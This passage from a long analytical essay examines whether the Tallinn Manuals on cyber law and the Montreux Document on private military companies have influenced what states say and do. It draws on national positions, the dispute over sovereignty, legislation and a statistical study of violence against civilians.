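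Efrony and Shany also considered doubts about the rules themselves. Critics had said that the rules were inadequate for the risks of cyber operations, neglected important state interests and did not represent all states' views. There was also deep uncertainty about whether states can exercise sovereignty over cyberspace as they do over land, sea and air.

Better drafting might persuade a government that finds a rule unclear or badly suited to the technology, but it will not persuade one that understands the rule and wants to remain free to break it. A government may stay publicly silent for either reason, so the eleven incidents cannot show which matters more.

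### The replies in the journal's symposium

The journal's online companion published several replies in 2019. The most fundamental criticism came from Lianne Boer, an international lawyer in Amsterdam, who argued in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* that Efrony and Shany had accepted the Manual's description of itself too readily. They wrote about a "Rule Book" and capitalised "Tallinn Rules", treating the text as a standard that states could follow or reject. An expert manual is not a source of international law, so they could not ask outright whether states complied with it, but words such as "follow" and "accept" come close to asking that.

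Boer's best example is the decision to leave out attacks from before 2013, which makes sense only if the Manual added something new. The Manual's experts say that they only restated existing law, in which case states already had the same obligations when those earlier attacks happened.

Beyond the problem Boer raises, the study has no baseline because it leaves out earlier incidents, such as the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia and Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Suppose that victims invoked international law in one of ten major incidents before the Manual and in three of ten afterwards. The Manual might then have had some effect, even though most governments still said nothing about the law. If the figure was three in ten both times, that would suggest no effect. A sample that begins in 2013 cannot show which of these happened,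 and even a change over time could have causes other than the Manual.

Boer also points out that a claim about existing law is hard to refute because it describes the law on a particular date, which was June 2012 for the first Manual and June 2016 for the second. When states later depart from a rule, the experts can reply that the law has changed, or that the commentary leaves more room than the rule suggests. In a 2013 talk that Boer quotes, Schmitt, who directed both projects, predicted that states would not accept some of the rules. He was convinced that the United States would treat a massively disruptive cyber attack as an armed attack even if it caused no damage or injury. A mismatch between the Manual and later practice therefore does not prove the experts wrong, but it makes the book less useful to a legal adviser who needs to know today's law.

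Many militaries have drawn on the San Remo Manual on war at sea, which, as Boer notes, has the same form as the Tallinn Manual. Boer therefore goes too far in suggesting that this form may doom a manual to go unused. The form may explain why scholars ask whether states use a manual, but it doesn't determine whether they do. Naval warfare had a much longer public record of practice than cyber operations did, which probably made its rules easier for governments to accept.

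Tsagourias is more patient. He borrows an image from the legal scholar Oscar Schachter, who compared a legal order to a three-storey building, with conduct on the ground floor, law on the second and public values at the top. Escalators and stairs connect the floors in both directions, so conduct and law can shape each other. If that is right, a few years of inconsistent practice may belong to an early stage in which states are still working out the rules. But this reply includes no date by which the rules should have taken hold, so it is compatible with almost any amount of silence from states.

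In *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, Kubo Mačák, then at the University of Exeter, defended the value of texts that states did not write. He described cyberspace as underregulated but not ungoverned, and attributed the underregulation to a strategic dilemma peculiar to cyberspace. States with strong cyber forces often depend heavily on vulnerable computers, so they have reason to want tight rules for their opponents and loose ones for themselves. States have also struggled to agree on new rules. China, Russia and some of their neighbours proposed an international code of conduct at the United Nations, but it included a duty to cooperate against "separatism" and "extremism" that Western governments disliked, and the United States rejected it.

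Expert groups can continue working when governments are deadlocked, and Mačák sees them as critical to developing the law. This persuasively explains why such texts exist and why a ministry might consult one. It is a weaker answer to Efrony and Shany, because a manual can be available for years without changing a decision.

### What public statements leave out

To show how much happens out of public view, Mačák begins with a late 2018 New York Times report that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in that year's midterm elections. Its lawyers presumably had to consider whether this was lawful. Under the Manual, for instance, a state may not take countermeasures merely because it expects a violation, so they would have needed to show either that the operation was lawful in itself or that it responded to an earlier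 breach. The public does not know what they advised or which texts they used.

*Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an article in the Texas Law Review, offers a reason to think that the Manuals influenced such discussions. An interpretation catalyst compels a government or another body to take a position on what a legal rule means. It can affect who takes part in the decision and how they frame it, and so what position they reach. According to the article, the Tallinn projects drove states to consider and develop the rules for cyberspace. The meetings in The Hague are a plausible example, since a ministry that wanted to comment on a draft first had to settle its own position. Such a ministry might reject the experts' reading and still have changed its policy because of their work.

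Case studies of known attacks also miss the operations that governments decided against. Suppose military lawyers review 20 proposed operations and use the Manual to persuade commanders to drop five. The other 15 go ahead, and three become public. A researcher who studies these three may well conclude that the Manual had no effect, although it stopped a quarter of the proposals. There is no evidence that anything like this happened. But if the Manual worked mainly by restraining governments before they acted, Efrony and Shany's method would be poorly suited to detecting its effect.

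The method is much better suited to the narrower question of whether states invoke the rules in public when they have an obvious opportunity. This matters because customary law develops partly through what states say the law requires, and a victim that calls an attack illegal makes it easier for the next victim to do so. The lack of public legal claims is direct evidence that this kind of influence is weak.

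### Incidents after 2018

Later accusations roughly test the forecast that states would turn to the rules as they responded to attacks together. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis found in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) that accusations between states had become more common but that accusers still did not invoke international law. Practice has been more varied in a few prominent cases since Efrony and Shany's article.

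| Incident | What the accusers said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian military intelligence operations against several targets, exposed in October 2018 | Britain called the attacks a "flagrant violation of international law" without naming a rule | Britain and its allies publicly identified the agency; the United States charged seven officers |
| Attack on Georgian websites and broadcasters, October 2019 | Georgia said Russia had infringed its sovereignty | Britain, the United States and others jointly condemned Russia |
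| Espionage through software from the company SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020 | The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service without alleging a breach of a specific rule of international law | The United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian officials |
| Attack on Albanian government services, July 2022 | The United States said Iran had disregarded a voluntary UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure | Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran; the United States imposed sanctions |

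The SolarWinds case counts least against the Manual, because the experts did not consider espionage unlawful in itself. Georgia's complaint matches a Tallinn rule most closely, but states do not always make a legal claim when they use the word "sovereignty". In February 2018 Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, malware that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and accused it of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty. Three months later the British attorney general denied that international law contains a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, so the February statement does not show that Britain accepted Rule 4.

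Joint responses became more common, as Efrony and Shany expected, but they did not depend on the Tallinn rules. The European Union created a sanctions regime for cyber attacks in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against six people and three organisations. The decision that established the regime states that sanctions on individuals do not amount to holding a foreign state responsible, and leaves each member government to decide whether to do so. The member states could therefore impose sanctions together without agreeing on whether another state had broken international law.

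In the Albanian case, officials did use a non-binding norm to explain what was wrong with an attack, but government experts had negotiated that norm. In 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states, without a vote, to be guided by the report containing it. The United States could therefore hold Iran to a standard backed by the whole Assembly, whereas the Tallinn rules had only the authority of the manual's own experts.

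## Document evidence: what states have written about cyber law

Governments have seldom called a particular cyber attack illegal, but many have published national positions explaining how they think international law applies to cyber operations, including which operations they consider unlawful. The lawyers who draft these positions have time to consult sources and sometimes cite them, so the Tallinn Manuals' influence should be easier to see here than in statements about particular attacks. National positions also have some legal weight, because customary international law depends partly on what states believe the law requires. They reveal much less about how those governments conduct their own cyber operations.

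### How many states have a position

Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave one of the earliest state positions on cyber law in 2012, a year before the first Manual appeared. Few governments followed until 2018 or 2019, but 25 had done so by November 2022. In September 2025 Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch of the NATO cyber centre in Tallinn, told a Council of Europe committee of legal advisers that 35 states and two international organisations had issued positions. Slovenia has since published one, bringing the total to at least 36 states. The organisations are the European Union and the African Union, whose 2024 common positions cover 27 and 55 members. More than 100 countries therefore have a position of some kind, although most did not write their own.

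The share is higher within NATO. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 paper by Kasper and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher at the centre, which counts 27 of the 32 allies as having a stated position. Seventeen of these have their own positions, and ten have only the declaration that the EU's Council adopted for all EU members on 18 November 2024. The other five allies (Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey) have neither.

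Governments had reasons besides the Manual to write these texts, and the Manual was perhaps not the main one. The UN General Assembly repeatedly invited states to share their views, and states tended to publish positions when UN talks called for them. The United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) collected positions from governments with members in one expert group. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) noted that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released theirs before the last session of a later working group in July 2025.

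Some evidence also suggests that the Manuals drove states to state their positions. Kasper helped run three closed meetings in 2024, where officials from 46 states discussed why a government would want a position. Some worried that non-state actors would fill the gap if governments kept quiet, and others that rich countries would dominate the discussion. The Manual is an obvious example of both, though the officials didn't necessarily have the Tallinn experts in mind. An official with either worry may write a position to contradict the Manual, which would still be a form of influence.

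### The dispute over sovereignty

Rule 4, the Manual's ban on violating sovereignty, is the best rule to trace through the documents because so many governments have responded to it. The experts recognised two grounds on which a remote operation could break it. The first is infringement of the target's territorial integrity, which they judged mainly by physical damage and loss of functionality. The second is interference with, or usurpation of, "inherently governmental functions", meaning tasks that belong to the state, such as running elections or collecting taxes. This second ground doesn't require physical damage. A foreign intelligence service that deletes the electoral roll a week before a vote interferes with such a function, and foreign police who search a computer remotely without the local government's consent usurp one.

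Lawyers disagreed from the start about whether this was existing law. Wheatley's *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) sets out both sides. Supporters of the rule point to the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters. They also cite the flight of an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960 and Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina the same year. Critics reply that these cases all involved ships, aircraft or agents on another state's territory, and so tell us little about code sent from abroad. Two of the critics, Robert Taylor and Gary Corn, who was then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argued in 2017 that sovereignty is a principle that gives rise to rules, such as the ban on intervention,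 and is not itself a rule that a state can break.

Wheatley agrees with the critics that the rule cannot be inferred from what states have done and said, but he thinks part of it can be deduced from the idea of a sovereign state, which has the exclusive right to perform a state's functions on its territory. On his reasoning, the foreign police in the example would break the rule, but the intelligence service that deletes the electoral roll would not. So although he is sympathetic to the rule, he supports a much narrower version than the experts claimed.

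The British government rejected Rule 4 altogether in the attorney general's speech of May 2018. When NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations, *AJP-3.20*, described such operations as potential breaches of sovereignty, Britain repeated its objection in a formal reservation, denying that current law contains a "specific rule or additional prohibition" for them beyond the ban on intervention. The difference matters in practice because intervention requires coercion. If British hackers disabled servers abroad without trying to coerce the other government, the operation could violate Rule 4 but would be lawful on the British view, as long as it was not a use of force.

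### What other governments took from the Manual

The Netherlands gave the Manual its clearest endorsement. In a July 2019 letter to parliament, reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, the foreign minister wrote that the government "in general" endorses Rule 4. He joined the rule's two grounds with "and", as if an operation had to meet both, whereas the experts treated either as enough. This looks like a slip in summarising the Manual, which suggests that the letter's drafters had not worked out the test for themselves. The minister also adopted some of the Manual's factors for deciding when a cyber operation is a use of force, such as the severity of its consequences and whether it is military in nature.

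The Dutch government was not a neutral reader, since it had hosted the consultations on the draft, and the contents page of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* lists a foreword by its foreign minister at the time, Bert Koenders. But other governments also drew on the Manual. The Cyber Law Toolkit is a public database that the NATO centre maintains with the University of Exeter and the Czech cyber security agency. Its entry *Sovereignty* also lists Canada and Germany as having expressly endorsed the Manual's view of what violates sovereignty, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as having followed it to some extent.

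Shared wording offers a rough check on that list. The Toolkit's entry reprints what governments had written about sovereignty by 2022. Of the 17 states from Australia to Norway in alphabetical order, five used the phrase "inherently governmental functions": Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway. The phrase alone is weak evidence of the Manual's influence, since American rules on government contracting used it long before. However, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway also paired interference with usurpation, as the experts did. This pairing is arbitrary enough that three governments would be unlikely to choose it independently. Most of the other 12 states did not use the Manual's terms. Japan and Brazil relied on judgments of the International Court of Justice to accept that sovereignty is a binding rule, so some states would probably have reached this conclusion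 without the experts.

Governments that accept the rule disagree about how much harm violates it. Canada says an operation can be a violation if it forces the victim to replace hardware, but probably isn't if it only requires rebooting or reinstalling the operating system. France treats any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state as a breach. The table applies five governments' published views to three hypothetical operations, each carried out remotely by a foreign state.

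| | Copies a ministry's files | Makes an office reinstall its operating systems | Blocks a hospital's patient records and endangers patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Germany | Probably not a violation | Possibly a violation, if the disruption is substantial | Very probably a violation |
| Canada | Not a violation | Probably not a violation | Violation |
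| New Zealand | Not a violation | Probably not a violation | Violation, if the harm is significant |
| United Kingdom | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule, but possibly a prohibited intervention |

Several governments outside the West are closer to France. Iran wrote in 2020 that unlawful intrusion into public or private systems may violate sovereignty, and China listed unauthorised penetration of networks as a possible violation. Brazil regards the interception of telecommunications as a violation, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' view that espionage is not unlawful in itself. The African Union's members went furthest in their common position, rejecting any minimum threshold of harm, so that a state violates sovereignty if it gains unauthorised access to infrastructure in another country.

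States can also want the same rule for different reasons. Lahmann, in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* (2021), distinguishes the United States and its closest intelligence partners, who want freedom to operate in foreign networks, from China, Russia and Iran, who want control over their own. He warns that when states endorse sovereignty as a rule, authoritarian governments can use it for their own ends. China's 2021 statement, for instance, includes both a ban on interference and a state's right to make its own internet policy. The intelligence partners have since proved less united than Lahmann's grouping implies, because New Zealand and Canada both accept the rule, with a high threshold.

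The Manual therefore did not settle whether, or when, a remote operation violates sovereignty. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law* quotes a 2019 statement by Estonia, which hosts the NATO centre, that the Manuals had "vastly developed academic understanding" of the law. In 2021 Estonia wrote that views differ on what constitutes a breach of sovereignty, and it did not adopt the experts' test. A UN expert group reported that year that principles flowing from sovereignty apply to states' use of computers, but it did not affirm the rule. The Manual gave governments a list of questions, and they now argue about whether sovereignty is a rule or a principle, whether access is enough or harm is necessary, and which functions are inherently governmental. In 2020 Israel declined to take a definite position, but it asked how to describe a government's interest in data it stores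 on servers abroad, which had also divided the experts.

### Agreement among NATO members

Kasper and Veersalu are more impressed by how much the allies agree on. According to ComplexDiscovery, they found that most allies would treat an operation with substantial harmful effects, such as injury or physical damage, as a breach of sovereignty, but not one with negligible effects. They would judge operations between these extremes case by case. None of the allies wants a new treaty, and they agree that a state can breach the ban on intervention by tampering with another's election and that whether an operation is a use of force depends on its effects.

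By contrast, HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, described NATO members' views on sovereignty as more divergent than a decade earlier. Both descriptions can be right, because each newly published position can add to the agreement on easy cases while revealing a dispute about hard ones. Nobody could see these differences when hardly any government had published its views. Most of the operations that states carry out cause harm between negligible and substantial, the range where states disagree. Kasper and Veersalu themselves warn that silence on an issue does not signal agreement.

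The law of armed conflict shows a similar pattern. Under Rule 92 of the Manual, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to cause injury, death, damage or destruction, and the allies' positions use nearly the same definition. The allies have not settled whether deleting civilian data counts as damage to an object, a question that also divided the experts. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) compare national interpretations of "attack" and "data". The broadest interpretation treats an operation that causes a loss of functionality as an attack and protects essential civilian data. Biggio and Kastelic expect national views to converge but never to become uniform.

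Much of this evidence comes from the NATO centre, which convened the Tallinn experts, helps maintain the database of positions, and employs one of the two people who found agreement among the positions. The centre has an interest in showing that states take up its work. The positions are public, so anyone can check the quotations, but a researcher from elsewhere might have stressed different passages.

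### Help with writing positions, and the next Manual

Governments without a position can now consult the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* from the NATO centre (CCDCOE), which Mačák, Dias and Kasper published in 2025. The Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries helped lead the project. The handbook explains why to have a position, how to draft one, which topics to consider and what format to use, and it ends with a two-page checklist. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) has also run informal workshops since 2022, in which governments discuss how the law applies to invented cyber incidents.

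The handbook leaves states to reach their own conclusions, but its chapter on substance lists questions for them to consider, under headings that include sovereignty as rule or principle, access or effects, and data as an object of attack. A small foreign ministry that has never considered these questions learns that other governments expect an answer. The handbook also suggests drawing on earlier national positions, along with UN documents and academic work. This will make the Manual's influence harder to trace, because a ministry that copies a paragraph from Canada adopts part of the Tallinn test without citing it. Counting citations would then understate the experts' influence, and counting the states that share a view would overstate how many had reached it independently.

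Officials also told the project that some governments stay silent because they lack the staff or the political will, and some because they want to keep their operational flexibility. A handbook can help only with the lack of staff.

Work on a third edition, Tallinn Manual 3.0, began in 2021, and the experts are supposed to take account of what states have done and said since 2017. As of mid-November 2026, the CCDCOE did not list the new edition among its recent publications. The centre says the project includes an assessment of cyber scenarios, with the aim of publishing a practical reference for cyber commands (CCDCOE, as of September 2025).

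The experts will have to decide how much weight to give the national positions. If they cite the Dutch letter as evidence that Rule 4 is law, they will partly be citing themselves. At the meetings Kasper described, nearly everyone thought positions have some legal weight, but the experts disagreed about whether a position can be state practice as well as evidence of what a state believes. If it can be both, a customary rule could emerge from documents alone, even if the states that wrote them did not change their conduct.

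### The older war manuals

Naval officers have had an expert manual for much longer. Many governments adopted provisions of the San Remo Manual of 1994 in their own military manuals. Adoption matters because soldiers may dismiss an international manual as the opinion of distant academics, while a national one is more like an order from a superior. The Norwegian Naval Academy also bases its cadets' training on the San Remo text. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare was "our bible," according to an officer who served in the air operations centre during the Libya campaign of 2011.

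The officer was talking to a retired Norwegian military lawyer who had helped write five international manuals, including that one and the San Remo Manual. The officer's remark does not show that a commander chose a different target because of a manual, and neither does what a lecturer told the same lawyer about the naval academy. The lawyer concedes that whether handy manuals lead soldiers to observe the law better could be "the theme of a research project of its own". But the remark is evidence that a manual was used during actual operations, and public documents about cyber operations provide no such evidence.

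Until about 2015, the main manuals covered different fields and rarely contradicted each other. That changed in 2023, when nine authors published the Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare. San Remo's Rule 102 makes a blockade unlawful if it does excessive harm to civilians, and the Newport Manual disputes this. It also treats two San Remo provisions on the marine environment as aspirations rather than law. A navy planning a blockade can now choose the manual that suits it. The theory of focal points predicts this weakness when experts compete, and here it affects the rules on which a commander has most reason to want a second opinion.

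A separate group began updating the San Remo Manual in 2019. The pandemic and a lack of money interrupted the work, and the Red Cross committee that convened the Montreux talks has since taken a leading role. If the new edition keeps the blockade rule, governments will have to say which manual they follow.

### From documents to operations

NATO's cyber doctrine is closer to a military manual, which instructs a state's own forces, than to a national position, which addresses other governments. It treats sovereignty as something an operation might breach, which gives allied planners a reason to ask about it. Britain evidently thought the wording important enough to object. The allies are now reviewing the doctrine, and Kasper and Veersalu want the new edition to build on the national positions. If it does, ideas from the Manual could reach planners through their own chain of command.

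The Manual already reaches military lawyers through training. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's headquarters for military development, says that member states routinely refer to the centre's legal materials and that these materials shape the legal part of cyber exercises with participants from more than 40 countries. This is a NATO body praising a NATO-accredited centre, but it is plausible that military lawyers learn to use the Manual in this way. Their advice on real operations remains secret.

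The positions themselves give some reason to doubt that accepting the rule changes what states do. Canada accepts sovereignty as a binding rule but says it does not prevent defensive measures in foreign networks if the effects are negligible. New Zealand makes a similar exception for necessary measures with "minimally destructive effects". Both also allow some espionage. A government that accepts the rule on these terms may not have to cancel any planned operations. A stricter reading would be harder to accept, and if a state with an active cyber force accepted one and then held back from operations, that would be better evidence of influence.

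Exercises might be a practical way to test for such an effect. The organisers could give the Manual to the lawyers on half of the teams, chosen at random, and compare which operations both groups of lawyers approve. This would measure decisions rather than documents, though it would not show what the same lawyers do when a minister wants an attack to go ahead.

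## Legal surveys: what states did with the Montreux Document

The Montreux Document's influence is easier to check than the Tallinn Manuals' because others can observe its good practices, such as licensing security companies and punishing misconduct. Several surveys have compared national laws with these practices or with similar criteria. However, a law that matches the Document may predate it or go unenforced.

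### What the surveys found

The first surveys came out in 2013, shortly before a conference on the Document's first five years. Switzerland had sent every participating state a questionnaire, and 20 of almost 50 replied. The United States and Iraq were not among them, although American contractors in Iraq had been a main reason for writing the Document. Buckland and Burdzy, in *Progress and Opportunities, Five Years On*, used the replies along with their own research. They worked for DCAF, a Geneva centre that later became the secretariat of the Montreux Document Forum, and the Swiss foreign ministry helped pay for the study. Even so, they reported six substantial gaps:

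- Laws were vague about which services companies may provide.
- It was often unclear whether laws applied to companies working abroad.
- Licensing agencies lacked staff and money.
- Agencies gave too little weight to past conduct and training, and too much to price.
- Few states checked systematically whether companies kept to their licences and contracts.
- Victims had little chance of holding a company liable.

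The most serious gap concerns work abroad, since the Document is mainly about companies that operate in other countries' wars. Buckland and Burdzy thought most participating states regulated private guards well at home. Ukraine, for example, had detailed rules on guards' use of force, but they were aimed at the domestic industry, and it was unclear whether they covered a Ukrainian company in another country. Germany had no specific law on companies working abroad.

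At about the same time, a human rights centre at American University in Washington published a "shadow report", *Montreux Five Years On*, which assessed some participating states on both parts of the Document. American University Washington College of Law's *Center for Human Rights Launches Report to Assess States’ Efforts* (2013) called progress "mixed", with some states doing well in some areas and others lagging. The report also asked for better oversight and easier access to justice for victims. Its contributors included a coalition that campaigns for control of the industry, so it is reassuring that the Swiss-funded researchers found similar problems.

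The UN working group on mercenaries did a much larger study, reviewing the laws of 60 states between 2013 and 2016. The group wanted a binding treaty and so had a motive to look for gaps. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2017) compares the laws on eight criteria: references to the conventions on mercenaries, scope, licensing, selection and training of staff, permitted activities, acquisition of weapons, use of force, and accountability.

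Nearly all the laws dealt with security guards and had little or nothing on military services. Most did not apply abroad. Only Switzerland specifically prohibited companies from taking a direct part in hostilities. The group found rules on reporting or punishing violations of human rights or humanitarian law in just five countries: Colombia, Guatemala, Peru, Switzerland and Tajikistan. India and Pakistan gave guards immunity for violations committed in "good faith".

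The working group did not compare participants in the Montreux Document with other states, but its findings allow a rough comparison. Of the five countries with rules on human rights violations, only Switzerland had joined the Document. Most of the participants in the sample had no such rules.

In April 2017 the Forum discussed a new study of how states were using the Document at a plenary meeting. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Mapping study on Montreux Document outreach and implementation* lists the study's three recommendations, which were that the Forum should support research on newer uses of private guards (such as in asylum centres), do more to involve participants from underrepresented regions, and circulate two new guides, one on drafting laws and one on drafting contracts. Buckland and Burdzy had asked for tools of this kind in 2013, so the Forum did respond to the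 gaps. But nine years after the Document appeared, states still needed help turning its good practices into law.

A more recent count seems more encouraging. In *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, the Swiss foreign ministry's 2023 interview for the Document's fifteenth anniversary, the ministry's Franz Perrez said that 46 of the 59 participating states had a specific law on private military and security companies. He did not say how many of these laws predated the Document or how many applied abroad.

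### How Switzerland turned good practices into duties

The clearest case of incorporation is Switzerland's Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad, in force since 2015. The Swiss foreign ministry says the Act's provisions draw extensively on the Document. The table matches some of the Document's good practices with Swiss rules, as the ministry and the UN working group describe them.

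| Good practice for states | Duty or power under Swiss law |
|---|---|
| Decide which services companies may not provide abroad | Companies may not take a direct part in hostilities abroad, recruit or train people to do so, or run a company from Switzerland that does |
| Set up a system for authorising services | Companies must declare each planned service in advance |
| Look into a company's past conduct | Officials investigate the company and the people involved |
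| Require training in human rights and humanitarian law | Companies must train staff in the relevant national and international law, including fundamental rights |
| Punish misconduct | Courts can impose fines or prison sentences for breaking the ban on hostilities |

A section of the foreign ministry that also handles export controls examines every declaration. Officials clarify what the service involves and sometimes consult other federal offices. They assess each case against the aims of the act, which include Swiss neutrality and respect for international law, and can prohibit all or part of the service. They can therefore intervene before a company starts work, whereas a criminal court can act only after someone has broken the law.

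Gabriel Lüchinger, who spoke for the ministry alongside Perrez, said that putting the good practices into a law was "a major challenge". The ministry had to explain the new duties to companies and give them tools to comply. By 2023 it had received more than 2,500 declarations, or about 300 a year, for services ranging from bodyguards to intelligence work and logistical support for foreign armies. Companies clearly use the procedure, but Lüchinger did not give the figures needed to judge whether it changes what they do: how many services the ministry prohibited, how many companies dropped or altered their plans, and how many never declared them.

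*Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)* (Buzatu and Siebens, 2024) reports that Switzerland has also made membership of the International Code of Conduct Association compulsory for certain services in dangerous environments. This is especially good evidence of influence, because Swiss officials might have thought of licensing and training on their own, but they could not have required companies to join the association if it had not existed. However, it shows the influence of the Code of Conduct, and only indirectly that of the Montreux Document.

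Switzerland was also an unusually willing adopter, because it had launched the Montreux talks and was partly copying its own ideas. The Document supplied the act's content, but much of the political pressure to pass it seems to have come from a controversy over Aegis Defence Services, a British company that worked for the US Department of Defense in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2010 Aegis set up an office in Switzerland, which still had no federal rules for such companies. Asked how this could happen two years after Montreux, Lüchinger answered that Switzerland had been meeting its international obligations. He was probably right, since the good practices are optional. Many people in Switzerland thought such a company did not fit the country's neutrality, and Lüchinger said the debate gave the law "additional impetus".

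### Purchasing in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments were major customers of the industry in Iraq and Afghanistan, so they could set conditions in their contracts without licensing anyone. In the defence act for fiscal year 2008, Congress told the Department of Defense to write rules on the selection, training, equipment and conduct of private guards in combat areas. The department later supported a management standard that companies must meet to compete for its contracts. Both governments now require membership of the Code's association for some contracts.

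This approach covers less than the Swiss act. A Swiss company that wants to guard an oil field in a war zone must declare the job whoever the client is. If a British company does the same work for an oil firm, the British government's purchasing rules don't apply because the government is not the customer. The UN working group noted that the American system is also weak because Congress passes a new defence act every year and can change the rules each time.

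Britain comes closest to being a country that used the Montreux Document as cover for not legislating. In 2002 the government published a discussion paper whose options included licensing companies that work abroad. In 2009, a few months after Montreux, it proposed a voluntary code instead, backed by its own purchasing. Ministers who did not want a licensing law could now point to an international process already under way. But they had not introduced one in the previous seven years either, when there was no such process, so a law may never have been likely.

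### Nisour Square and what the text added

On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards working for the US State Department opened fire in Nisour Square and killed 17 Iraqis. Three years earlier, investigators had implicated contractors in the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. These incidents gave governments good reasons to regulate the industry even without the Montreux Document. The dates of some national measures help to separate the document's influence from that of the incidents.

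| Measure | Date | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| South African laws on foreign military assistance and mercenaries | 1998 and 2006 | Soldiers of the apartheid era had gone into private security |
| Swiss decree on the government's own hiring of guards | 2007 | The Montreux talks were under way, but the Document did not yet exist |
| US defence act ordering rules for guards in combat areas | January 2008 | Scandals in Iraq |
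| **Montreux Document** | **September 2008** | |
| Norwegian amendment against military activities by companies abroad | June 2009 | An older voluntary text and domestic concern |
| Swiss act on services abroad | In force 2015 | Aegis and the Montreux Document |

The American act became law four months after Nisour Square and eight months before the Document. Norway's amendment came late enough to have resulted from Montreux, but Buckland and Burdzy connect it with the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a text from 2000 on how companies should protect their operations. Of these measures, only the Swiss act clearly draws on the Document.

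The Document still gave officials a text to copy when a scandal made them want a law. It also made the claim that the companies worked in a legal vacuum harder to defend, which Perrez considers one of its main achievements. The UN working group wrote that the Document's Forum and the Code had "clearly led to improved standards across the industry". The group regards voluntary texts as inadequate, so its favorable judgment carries some weight, but it did not compare standards before and after.

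DCAF's *Joining the Montreux Document reduces the incidence of violence against civilians* (2022) supports the Document with a finding that violence against civilians fell by 72% where governments involved in the Montreux process hired private forces. The figure comes from Penel and Petersohn's *Commercial Military Actors and Civilian Victimization*, which studied countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East that had experienced a civil war, and counted civilians whom governments or armed groups had deliberately killed.

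Penel and Petersohn's data end in 2011, only three years after the Document appeared. To get a longer period, they treated the first signatories as committed from 2005, when discussions were starting, so about half of the "Montreux" period comes before the Document. They argue that signing was the last step in a long process. That is reasonable for studying which governments behave well, but it does not help to show what the text itself did.

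The 72% is also easy to misread. The model includes one coefficient for the future signatories in all years (0.9) and another for the same governments from 2005 on (−1.31). Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the ratio between two rates of killing:

- Before 2005: *e*^0.9 ≈ 2.46, so the rate was about two and a half times that of the other cases in the data.
- The change from 2005: *e*^−1.31 ≈ 0.27, a fall of about 73%, which is almost exactly the published figure.
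- From 2005 on, compared with the other cases: *e*^(0.9 − 1.31) ≈ 0.66, or about 34% lower.

The figure apparently describes how far the signatories fell from a high starting point, and their advantage over other governments was about half as large. The model has no term for changes after 2005 that affected signatories and other states alike. Two signatories, Angola and Sierra Leone, had hired private soldiers in civil wars that ended in 2002, so part of the fall may be due to peace. The model adjusts for ongoing civil wars but may miss other changes that come when a war ends.

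Penel and Petersohn's own theory suggests a further explanation. They use membership as a sign that a government is satisfied with the international order and has much to lose by breaking its rules. Such a government would be less likely to hire people to kill civilians even without the Montreux Document. Repeating the analysis with a one-year delay gave similar results for the signatories. This makes it less likely that violence influenced the hiring, but it does not rule out that better-behaved governments were the ones that joined. DCAF's claim that joining "reduces" violence goes beyond this evidence.

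### Wagner and weak enforcement

Russia has not joined the Document. From 2014 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and the Russian government long denied any connection with it. In 2023, after Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a short mutiny, President Putin said that the state had fully financed the group. UN investigators found that Malian troops and foreign personnel killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022. Witnesses and other governments linked the foreign personnel to Wagner.

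Part One of the Document covers this situation by restating the rule that a state is responsible for a company acting on its instructions or under its control. That rule binds Russia as customary law whether or not Russia joins the Document. But Russia had used Wagner partly to avoid being held responsible, and the Document offers no way to enforce the rule against a government that does this. When the interviewer asked whether Wagner cast doubt on the Document's effectiveness, Lüchinger said it did not, because scandals had always shaped regulation and smaller local companies provide most security services. That answer defends the Document's usefulness for ordinary guards, but it doesn't address the people most at risk from private armies.

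Enforcement is also weak where the companies work. Buckland and Burdzy found that host states often could not investigate or prosecute foreign companies. In Iraq, an order by the American-led occupation authority barred Iraqi courts from trying contractors until 2009, so the Nisour Square guards stood trial in the United States. Their lawyers argued that the statute covered only contractors who supported the Department of Defense, and Blackwater had been protecting diplomats. A jury convicted four guards in 2014, but President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

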